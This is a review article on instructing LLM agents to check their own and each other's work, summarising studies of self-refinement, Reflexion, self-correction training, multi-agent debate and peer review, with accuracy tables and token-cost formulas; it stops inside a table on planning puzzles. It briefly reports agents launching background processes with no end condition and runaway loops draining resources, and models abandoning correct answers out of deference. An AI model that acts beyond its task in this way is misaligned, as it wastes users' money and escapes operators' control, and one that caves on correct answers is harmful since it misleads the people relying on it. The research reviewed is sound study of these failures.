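# When Telling AI Agents to Check Themselves and Each Other Makes Them Perform Worse

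## How agents are told to check their own and each other's work

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces text in reply. Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and decides what to do next. Agents now write software, search documents and carry out office tasks with many steps, but they make mistakes. Developers therefore often tell agents to reread their drafts, respond to a critic, review another agent's work or watch other agents for errors. This checking catches some mistakes, but it also leads some agents to abandon right answers, repeat themselves or run up large computing bills. Researchers disagree about when it is worthwhile.

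### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request. Codex keeps each request to the model self-contained, so it resends the entire history every time.

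*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) separates this inner cycle from an outer loop that a person designs around it. The outer loop has a trigger that starts the work, a goal, a verification step, a stopping rule and a memory on disk. A checking instruction can go in either place. In the inner cycle, it is a sentence in the prompt, and how much checking happens depends on the model's output. In the outer loop, software can run the check on every pass.

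### Four kinds of checking instruction

Suppose an agent has written a function that calculates discounts on invoices. The simplest instruction asks for reflection: "Reread your function, list anything wrong with it, then write a corrected version." Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned this into a procedure with one model and three prompts. The first prompt produces a draft, y₀. The second shows the model its draft and asks for feedback, fb₀, that names a concrete fault and a concrete remedy. For a program that summed the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the feedback pointed out the slow method and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2. The third prompt asks for a revision, and it carries the whole record so far:

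yₜ₊₁ = M(p ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

Here M is the model, p is the instruction to revise, x is the task, and ‖ joins the pieces into a single text. The record should help the model avoid repeating an error, and it makes each round longer than the last. The cycle ends when the feedback contains a signal to stop or after a set number of rounds, which was at most four in the experiments.

An agent may instead have to answer a critic: "A reviewer says your function mishandles refunds. Reply to each point, and change the code where the reviewer is right." The critic can be a person, a second model or the same model with a different prompt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same model for every step. One call answers a question, a second reviews the answer and writes feedback, and a third answers the question again, given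 the feedback, so one round takes three calls and two rounds take five. One of their review prompts told the model that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", which allowed it to conclude that nothing was wrong, but many critic prompts don't allow that conclusion.

In peer review, one agent judges another's work and sends back comments or a verdict. The reviewing agent might be told, "Another agent wrote this function. Accept it or reject it, and give your reasons." Macedo calls the two roles maker and checker. Of fifty publicly catalogued loop designs that Macedo classified by hand, 18 percent split the roles this way and 78 percent ran a single agent.

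In a debate, agents review each other's answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model first answer a question independently. The software then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response, and it repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds of debate after the opening answers, for a total of nine responses per question. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) summarizes the procedure as one in which each agent sees all the previous round's answers, including its own, before revising, and a majority vote after the last round picks the result.

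In one example from Du and colleagues, agents had to count the gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly answered 595 and another answered 225. After reading the first agent's solution, the second changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. The same tendency to adopt a peer's answer could have led the first agent to accept the second's error. Du and colleagues described the models as relatively "agreeable", and found that prompts encouraging more stubbornness produced longer debates and better final answers.

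Researchers have since published many studies of debate, most with similar designs. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies, excluding self-reflection by a single agent and one-way feedback. About 72 percent of the designs connect every agent to every other, and 86 percent pass messages on word for word, both of which take a lot of computation. Motger and colleagues attribute these choices to convention, since few researchers had systematically compared the alternatives.

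The remaining kind of instruction is to watch other agents while they work: "Follow the other agents' activity log. If you see a mistake, tell the agent to stop and explain why." A watcher's comments can interrupt the work because it reads actions in progress, whereas a peer reviewer usually gets a finished piece. The interrupted agent may reply, and agents told to watch one another then have to check the reply too.

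### A second look and new evidence

Suppose an agent writes a discount function that returns the wrong amount for refunds. If the agent only looks at its work again, it has the same code, task and model as when it made the error. This is unaided self-correction, which papers call intrinsic self-correction. If the software runs a test and the function fails, the agent has new information. The test result is grounded feedback, which is evidence from outside the model, such as a failed test, a proof checker's verdict or a retrieved document.

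Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, where its first answers were right 75.8 percent of the time. When the software held the answer key and stopped the revision as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 89.7 percent. Without the key, one round of self-correction lowered accuracy to 38.1 percent. No real user can reach the 89.7 percent, because the software used the key to protect every right answer from revision and to give the model more guesses whenever it was wrong. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. But the comparison shows that, without the key, the model lacked a reliable way to tell whether its current answer needed changing.

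Madaan and colleagues are far more favourable to reflection, but they ran into the same obstacle. Their procedure improved results on mathematics by at most 0.2 percentage points, and in 94 percent of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain exceeded five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. A later benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), found improvements from correction both with and without external support, with steadier results when support was available.

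Huang and colleagues count comments from other models as external feedback, along with feedback from tools and humans. This grouping is slightly awkward because a second model supplies evidence only if it runs the code. If it only reads the code, it supplies another opinion, which may rest on the same misreading.

Macedo ranks deterministic checks, such as an assertion that passes or fails, highest, followed by fixed rules over text, slower results from tests and live use, a model acting as judge, and finally a human checkpoint, which Macedo classes as supervision. Half of the fifty designs relied mainly on deterministic checks, and 22 percent relied mainly on a model's judgment.

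### Four harms

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on the balance between two rates: the correction rate, the share of initially wrong answers it makes right, and the corruption rate, the share of initially right answers it makes wrong. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had models reconsider their clues in the word game Codenames. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved on the same game, so the drop seems specific to this model on this task.

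Agents can also fall into loops, repeating actions that bring no new information. *DeLoop* (2026) compared coding runs with and without loops. With Qwen3-8B, the looping runs took 10.5 more actions on average and produced about 11,000 more tokens (the words or pieces of words that providers bill for). They failed 85 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the other runs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the failure rates were 48 and 12 percent. Hard tasks may cause both looping and failure, so these gaps may overstate how much the loops themselves reduce accuracy.

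Stalling is continued checking or discussion that brings the task no closer to completion. *HCP-MAD* (2026), a design for two-agent debate, describes the simplest case, where the agents keep their different answers, A and B, round after round. In a related pattern, the agents swap answers, so AB becomes BA and then AB again, which is both a loop and a stall. Stalling is harder to see when an agent grades its own progress over a long job. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) points out that research on self-evaluation mostly covers single tasks or short series of attempts, and rarely covers runs too long to fit in one context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

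A runaway run keeps using computation or money because its loop has no effective limit. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system fell into conversations that used up resources. They also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending.

The checking instruction is sometimes to blame when agents fail to stop, since prompts that tell two agents to keep reviewing each other give them a reason to continue. In other cases the fault is a missing limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 places where a loop could continue indefinitely because it had no effective bound. Seventeen were retry loops, sixteen were repeated tool calls and fourteen were conversations between agents with no cap on turns.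 Only five were in the category that includes feedback from an evaluator. In one project, the software kept asking the model for a plan until a parser accepted it. A cap on retries would have fixed this without removing the check.

Hou and colleagues analysed code, so their count covers possible runaways and doesn't measure how often they occur. A cap limits the bill for a pointless exchange but doesn't make the exchange useful.

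### What the checking costs

Suppose an agent starts with 4,000 tokens of context and each round of checking adds 1,500 tokens of critique and revision. If the software resends the history each time, the first round reads 4,000 tokens, the second 5,500 and the third 7,000. Total input over n rounds is

4,000n + 750n(n−1)

so three rounds read 16,500 tokens and twenty rounds read 365,000. Rounds went up less than sevenfold and input twenty-two-fold.

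Providers reduce this with caching, which stores the computation for text the model has already processed. Bolin explains that when the cache works, computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026), a practitioner's guide, reports a saving of up to 90 percent on input. The right-hand column below applies that full discount to all resent text.

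| Rounds | Input tokens | Equivalent at full price, with resent text 90% cheaper |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 16,500 | 7,950 |
| 10 | 107,500 | 26,500 |
| 20 | 365,000 | 65,750 |

The discount applies only when the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. An agent rereading its own work usually meets that condition, but a reviewer with different opening instructions, different tools or a different underlying model is charged full price for its first reading. Caching also does not reduce the cost of newly written text.

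Adding agents or rounds to a debate rapidly increases the amount of text the agents must read. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, calculate the input tokens used when K agents debate over R rounds with answers of L tokens. Before round r, the history holds K(r−1)L tokens. All K agents must read it, so that round uses K²(r−1)L input tokens, and the total over all rounds is K²LR(R−1)/2. Doubling the number of agents therefore quadruples the input, and doubling the number of rounds increases it by slightly more than a factor of four. In one example, three agents used about 59,000 tokens over five rounds on grade-school mathematics problems, which by the formula implies answers of only about 660 tokens each.

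The number of separate peer reviews grows in much the same way. If each of N agents reviews every other, a round needs N(N−1) reviews, which is six for three agents and 90 for ten. If each piece of work is 1,500 tokens long, the ten agents read a total of 135,000 tokens before revising anything.

### Three positions

Madaan and colleagues argue that checking improves reliability because a model can often find and fix its mistakes on a second pass. Huang and colleagues argue that critique without new evidence does harm, because a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones will change some of the right ones to wrong ones. Stav and colleagues argue that whether checking helps depends on measurable conditions, such as how easily the model can test an answer against the task's stated requirements.

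## The case for reflection and peer review

Judging work is often easier than producing it, and a reader who could not write a proof may still find the error in it. Supporters of reflection expect the same of language models. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) reports that strong models can often complete part of a mathematical proof when given the rest, even if they cannot write the whole proof from scratch. A draft already supplies much of the solution, so the second attempt should be easier than the first.

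Many errors in first drafts are also slips that the model can fix. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but then wrote that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. On a second look, it replaced the 8 with a 1, multiplied out to 24 and reached the right remainder, 3. Kumar and colleagues had trained this model to correct itself, but this kind of slip is common.

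Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, put the idea into a formula. Suppose a question has k possible answers. The model's reasoning is heading for the right one with probability λ, and with probability h a slip diverts it to one of the others. The probability that the written answer is right is then

λ(1 − h) + (1 − λ)h/(k − 1)

Here λ(1 − h) covers sound reasoning without a slip, and the remainder covers mistaken reasoning that a slip happens to correct. With four options, λ = 0.8 and h = 0.15, the model answers correctly 69 percent of the time, so a second pass that removed every slip would gain 11 points. It would not help with the 20 percent of questions on which the reasoning itself is wrong. If slips are independent, a majority vote over fresh samples would recover most of the same 11 points without reflection, because the intended answer would appear in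 about 85 percent of samples and each alternative in about 5 percent.

Supporters sometimes appeal to human learning as well. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026) cites a 1989 study in which students who more often explained worked examples to themselves were better at solving later problems. The paper, which is theoretical, treats self-critique in a model as a counterpart of that habit. But people constantly check their thinking against what they see and what others tell them, and Han and colleagues conclude, largely in agreement with the critics, that a model's reflective loop is reliable only when it has signals from outside the model.

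### Improving a draft

Madaan and colleagues tested their reflection procedure, Self-Refine, on seven tasks in 2023. They compared single answers from GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 with the same models' refined answers. Scores rose by about 20 points on average, but the gains varied enormously by task. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | One pass | After refinement | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
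| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 | 49.2 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a passage | 3.8 | 36.2 | 32.4 |
| Writing a sentence around 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 | 28.8 |
| Coining an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 | 25.6 |
| Making code run faster | 27.3 | 36.0 | 8.7 |
| Solving mathematics problems | 92.9 | 93.1 | 0.2 |

The largest gains came on open-ended writing and the smallest on reasoning. Writing might benefit because some of its errors are easy to find. A model that must fit thirty concepts into a sentence can easily leave one out, but it can just as easily find the omission by going down the list. An arithmetic error in a fluent solution is much harder to see. GPT-4 had little room to improve on mathematics, but GPT-3.5 started at 64.1 percent and gained nothing, so a lack of room doesn't explain the result.

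The scores also measure different things. The mathematics scores are the share of problems solved. The conversation scores are shares of a head-to-head comparison, so they add up to 100. Judges preferred the refined reply about three times as often as the first draft, which does not mean that the share of good replies rose by 49 points. Kumar and colleagues also object that Madaan and colleagues used weak prompts for the first drafts, which left more room for improvement than a well-designed prompt would have.

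Even so, the experiments give some reason to think that the feedback itself helped. When ChatGPT revised passages without writing feedback first, it scored zero on sentiment reversal. With generic feedback it scored 31.2, and with feedback that named a specific fault and remedy, 43.2. On code speed the corresponding scores were 24.8, 26.0 and 27.5, a much smaller difference. To check whether the gains came merely from having more attempts, Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT write four separate drafts. Human judges still preferred the refined output to all four.

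Bad feedback caused most of the failures. Madaan and colleagues read 70 cases in code optimization and mathematics, half successes and half failures. In 33 percent of the failures, the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61 percent it proposed an unsuitable fix. In the other 6 percent, the model mishandled good feedback. A third of the successes came despite feedback that was partly wrong. Weaker models lacked the basic skills to give and use feedback. Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, struggled to write feedback in the required format, and when it received correct feedback, it often repeated its old answer or invented a conversation.

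### Learning from a failed attempt

Self-Refine improves one piece of text. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended reflection to agents that act over many steps and can start again after a failure. The agent attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A model reads the record of the attempt and the score, then writes a short lesson. The software adds the lesson to the prompt for the next attempt. The cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt. The software keeps only the latest one to three lessons so that the prompt stays short.

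In ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text, one task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up a mug from the desk where the lamp stood, went to a different desk to look for a lamp, and failed. It then wrote that it should go to desk 1, find the lamp and look for the mug there. On the second trial it finished the task in three actions.

Shinn and colleagues tested this procedure on household tasks, several collections of programming problems, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The household agent ran on GPT-3, and the other results below are for GPT-4. All scores are percentages.

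| Task | Without reflection | With Reflexion | Judge of each attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Household tasks | about 75 | 97 | Simulator and a rule for spotting repetition |
| HotpotQA, passages supplied | 68 | 80 | Answer key |
| HotpotQA, agent searches Wikipedia | 39 | 51 | Answer key |
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | Tests written by the model |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 | Tests written by the model |
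| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | Tests written by the model |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | Tests written by the model |
| LeetCode, hard problems | 7.5 | 15.0 | Tests written by the model |

None of these agents relied on rechecking alone. In the simulated household, the simulator signalled when a task was complete, and a simple rule triggered reflection when the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times or took more than 30 actions. Agents that restarted under the same rule but wrote no lessons stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial, while the reflecting agents kept improving through the twelfth. The comparison is good evidence for writing lessons down, but only for agents that have found out they failed.

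On HotpotQA, the software compared each answer with the key and let the agent retry only its failures, so reflection could never damage a right answer. The answer key gave the same protection in the experiment by Huang and colleagues on everyday reasoning. The written lesson still had some value of its own in this favourable setting, since an agent that kept one scored eight points higher than an agent that kept only the record of its latest attempt.

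The programming agents had no answer key, so the model wrote up to six tests from the problem description, and the software ran the program against them. When a test failed, the model explained the failure and tried again. This is grounded feedback, but it is only as reliable as the tests. On MBPP in Python, a set of short programming exercises, 16.3 percent of the programs that passed their tests were wrong, and Reflexion lowered accuracy. On HumanEval in Python, the figure was 1.4 percent, and accuracy rose by 11 points.

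Shinn and colleagues then removed the tests and the reflections separately, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 30 of the problems in a single attempt. With reflection but no tests it solved only 26, because it could not tell correct programs from broken ones and kept editing both. With tests but no reflection it solved 30 again, because the tests caught errors but the repairs did not address them. With both it solved 34. Reflection helped GPT-4 repair programs that failed a test, but did harm when there were no tests. Each difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but the pattern fits the rest of the study.

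*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested reflection in an even more favourable setting. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Whenever a model was wrong, it saw the correct answer and wrote a reflection. The software then blacked out the answer, and the model tried the question again. Every model improved with every kind of reflection. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 78.6 percent to 82.7 percent when it learned only that it had been wrong, to 87.6 percent with its own explanation of the error, and to 93.2 percent with all the kinds of reflection together.

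These figures are weak evidence about ordinary reflection, where nobody supplies the answer. The models retried only their wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall. The bare retry fixed 41 of GPT-4's 214 wrong answers, or 19 percent, about what random guessing would achieve on questions with four or five options. The much larger gain from full reflection came from text that the model had written while it could see the correct answer. Renze and Guven acknowledge that explanations and worked solutions point indirectly towards the answer even after the redaction. The experiment does show that models can follow a good diagnosis once they have one, although Gemini 1.5 Pro barely benefited, reaching 81.3 percent on a bare retry and 81.5 percent with full reflection.

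Self-Refine and Reflexion are now mostly of historical interest as practical methods. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both without outside feedback on number puzzles, word sorting, chess and competition mathematics. Each method lowered average accuracy for three of the four models tested, which were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But a second pass did work when they used their own method, Self-Thought. The model first restates the task as a template that lists its variables, constraints and problem type. It then solves the task again with the template and the old answer in view, without being asked to find faults in that answer.

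Average accuracy rose from 30 to 54 percent for GPT-4o mini, from 34 to 51 for GPT-4o, from 73 to 78 for o3-mini and from 69 to 72 for DeepSeek-R1. Self-Refine and Self-Thought differed most with GPT-4o mini on Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that turns four numbers into 24. Self-Refine corrected wrong answers on 11 percent of the puzzles and made right answers wrong on 24 percent, while Self-Thought did so on 51 and 2 percent, respectively. Some of this gain may come from a clearer description of the puzzle, which could have helped the first attempt too. The result is still encouraging for supporters of reflection, since the second pass used no outside evidence and rarely made a right answer wrong.

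### Training models to correct themselves

Training might produce useful self-correction even if prompting cannot do so reliably. Kumar and colleagues first collected examples of good corrections and trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate them, using MATH, a set of competition math problems. In the table below, the last two columns convert their counts into correction and corruption rates. All figures are percentages.

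| Training examples | First attempt | Second attempt | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

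The untrained model lost 11.2 points by reconsidering. In the three better cases, imitation eliminated that loss, but mainly because the model became less likely to change anything. The correction rate never rose above about 12 percent, and in the last row the model made no useful or harmful changes.

Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. First, the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, a model can score well by giving its best answer first and then repeating it with superficial edits, so it never learns to correct anything.

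Their method, SCoRe, replaces imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In each exercise, the model answers, then is told that there "might be an error" and that it should fix "the error, if any". An answer checker compares both attempts with the answer key. The first stage of training improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, which prevents training from improving only the first answer. The second stage trains both attempts together and adds a bonus for improvement between them, so that correcting a wrong answer earns a larger reward than being right both times.

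The answer key is present only during training. Afterwards the model must decide on its own whether to change its answer, so SCoRe directly challenges the claim that models cannot correct themselves without new evidence. Kumar and colleagues report that self-correction improved by 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval relative to the untrained models. On MATH, the untrained model's second attempt was 11.2 points worse than its first, so the trained model's second attempt was only about 4.4 points better than its first. The change from a loss to a gain matters more for the argument than the size of the effect. SCoRe remains a standard baseline for newer methods, and *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) trains two base models with its recipe for this purpose.

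Newer work trains models to correct a solution while they are still writing it. The method in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains a model, given the correct opening of a solution, to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. It then inserts a wrong step and trains the model to prefer a continuation that flags and repairs the error to one that builds on it. A variant adds error explanations written by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

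In one problem from that study, a custodian cleans 80 classrooms over five days, at 15 minutes each, and the task is to find what percentage of each eight-hour day is spent cleaning. The untrained model divided the total cleaning time by a single day's work and got 250 percent. It flagged this as impossible but kept repeating the same calculation. The trained model also started with 250 percent, but it found the source of the error, divided by all five days' work and got the correct answer, 50 percent.

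The gains were modest. Across seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With the explanations from GPT-4o, the gains rose to 1.4 and 0.9. Much of the improvement came from better reasoning, since by itself the existing method used for the first stage raised accuracy by 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. Training in correction seems to have added a few tenths of a point on each test.

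Catching more errors did not bring higher accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier method called S²R trained the model to flag 55 percent of its wrong steps, and the model scored 48.7 percent on MATH. The variant with explanations flagged only 36 percent but scored 51.7 percent. The reason may be that a model that flags more steps also flags more correct ones.

### Refining answers or sampling new ones

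Every round of refinement takes computation that could have been used for fresh attempts. The usual alternative is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, so supporters of reflection need to show that revising a draft works better than starting again.

In August 2026 Bilal and colleagues compared the two approaches in mathematics, with a system that combines them. The model first writes eight independent solutions, then refines each over four rounds. In each round it continues or rewrites the solution, criticizes it, and uses the criticism to correct it. A majority vote over the eight refined solutions gives the final answer. One baseline takes the vote over the eight unrefined solutions, and another uses a separate model, trained to score mathematics, to pick the best of them. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over five sets of problems.

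| Model | Vote over eight | Scoring model picks from eight | Refine, then vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 42.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 15.0 | 25.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 23.3 | 24.9 |

Refinement outperformed plain voting for all four models, but it used far more computation. Both methods started with eight solutions per problem, and refinement then added 96 model calls, for a total of 104 against eight for voting. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge the unequal budgets, but they offer a reason to doubt that a larger vote would catch up. On problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, two samples contained about 1.2 distinct lines of reasoning on average, and 32 contained only about 2.5, so extra samples mostly repeated earlier reasoning. But voting can also benefit from repetition, because more samples make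 it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Without a vote that uses the same amount of computation, the result does not show that refinement is the better use of it.

Bilal and colleagues also tested the system without the critic, so that the model continued and corrected its solutions without first listing their faults. The critic helped on most of the tests. On MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 55.6 to 58.0 percent and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 80.4 to 81.6. The smaller model scored 29.4 percent with the plain vote, so repeated rewriting without criticism accounted for 26.2 points of its 28.6-point gain, and the critic added the other 2.4. Even that small addition may partly reflect extra computation, since removing the critic also removed a call from every round.

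One geometry problem shows how uneven the criticism was. The right answer was 28 degrees, and one of the eight solutions had it from the start. In the second round, the critic rightly objected to that solution's reasoning but proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle negative. The model did not use the equation, but it rebuilt its argument and kept 28 degrees. Another solution had the right answer in rounds two and three but lost it in round four, when the critic missed the new error. Five of the eight solutions ended at 28 degrees, so the vote gave the right answer. Across the tests, corrections to individual solutions sometimes did more harm than good, and voting offset much of that harm, a protection that an agent refining a single draft lacks.

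### Adding a second reader

One argument for peer review is that a model that misread a question may misread it again when it reflects, while a second agent comes to the work without the first one's assumptions. A second agent can also provide a warning that a lone agent rereading its work doesn't get. If two agents give different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement shows where to look.

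Du and colleagues first argued for debate on these grounds in 2023. They reported that debating agents did better than a single agent at mathematics and strategic reasoning and made fewer false statements on factual tasks. Researchers have since questioned how much of the improvement comes from the exchange rather than from voting on several answers.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, their own virtual machines, and a forum where they could coordinate. The prompt told them to review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was both real and new. For comparison, independent agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating.

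With Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinated agents used roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents 310,000, so working together appears to be about three times as efficient.

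Much of that advantage came from where the agents could look. Anthropic confined the independent agents to each project's core directories but let the coordinated agents search anywhere, and about half of the flaws the coordinated agents found were outside those directories. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core directories, the two methods found a comparable number per token. The two methods also found largely different flaws, with only 12 appearing on both lists. The coordinated agents missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

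The experiment is evidence that a large group of agents can do useful work when instructed to review one another. The group found new flaws at a roughly constant rate over a long run, and its members built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Searching for software flaws suits this arrangement because an agent that misses a flaw does not disrupt the other agents' searches.

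The result is much weaker evidence for peer review itself. The coordinated agents reviewed each other's findings, but they also had a forum, the freedom to choose where to search, and time to specialize, any of which could explain the difference in results. Peer review may also have helped mainly by weeding out false reports, a benefit that a count of confirmed flaws would not capture. A direct test would compare two groups with the same forum, tools, token budget and freedom to search, only one of which is told to review.

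## The case against critique without new evidence

Huang and colleagues make the sceptics' case by asking why a model doesn't give the right answer the first time if it can correct its own reasoning. Rereading might catch a careless slip, but a model that got a problem wrong because it lacked some knowledge still lacks it when it rereads its solution.

Supporters reply that checking a solution is easier than finding one, but Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubt that this holds for language models. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, they trace the belief to the theory of computation, which includes many problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions a program can check quickly, such as sudoku. That comparison concerns the number of steps an algorithm needs. A model that produces answers resembling its training text may not be running such an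 algorithm, so checking could be as hard for it as solving.

Asking a model to reconsider may also in itself make its answer worse. Huang and colleagues argue that a well-trained model with a good prompt should already give its best answer. Feedback that adds no facts still changes the prompt, so it can pull the model away from that answer. People also tend to ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake, and a model trained on human writing may treat the question as a hint that its answer is wrong. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes giving up a correct answer after this question as instability or undue deference to the user.

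However, the claim that a model cannot recognize its own errors is too strong. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes an experiment by Tsui in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors presented as outside input. Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain the failures. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5 percent across 14 open models. The result is still a reason not to rely on a model to review its own work within the same conversation.

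### GPT-4 on school arithmetic

In 2023 Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a random sample of 200 problems from GSM8K, and it solved 191. They then had it review and revise every answer. It had 183 right answers after one unaided revision and 178 after two. When the software used the answer key to let GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers, as in the test on everyday reasoning, the score rose from 191 to 195.

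The result with the answer key overstates the benefit of reflection because the score could not fall. GPT-4 reached 195 by fixing four of its nine errors in up to two attempts. Without the key, one revision lowered its score by eight, so it must have changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones, depending on how many of the nine errors it fixed.

Being told that an answer is wrong is itself useful information. Stechly and colleagues point out that on a multiple-choice question with n options, a program that never repeats a rejected answer will succeed after at most n − 1 rejections, even if it doesn't analyze its mistakes.

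A net loss of eight answers in 200 could partly be chance, particularly since GPT-4's answers varied randomly from run to run. But Huang and colleagues found losses with other models too. On the same kind of problem, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5 to 88.0 percent and Llama-2 from 62.0 to 43.5 percent after one revision. These two models ran without random sampling, and their prompt allowed that the first answer might be right. Other prompt wordings changed the size of the losses but never produced a gain. But GPT-3.5 lost less than one point on arithmetic, and GPT-4's HotpotQA score did not change until the second revision.

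The instruction to "find problems with your answer" implies that there is a problem, and GPT-3.5 reported one both when its answer was wrong and when it was right. In the first case, a party host needed 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests would not come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, so it counted them twice. After the instruction, it removed the double count and got the right total, $24. In the second case, a man ate two yogurts a day, priced at four for $5, and GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he would spend $75 in 30 days. After the same instruction, it said it had made a mistake and gave a wrong answer.

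### Planning with and without a sound verifier

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle whose solutions a short program can check: Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it must find a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its actions and properties renamed to obscure their meaning. GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate call to GPT-4 accepted or criticized it. If the second call rejected the solution, the software added the criticism to the prompt and tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

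They then replaced GPT-4's judgment with a sound verifier, a program that accepts every right solution and rejects every wrong one. The table shows the percentage of 100 puzzles solved in each condition.

| Puzzle | Single attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier says only that the answer is wrong | Verifier names the first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts with verifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
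| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
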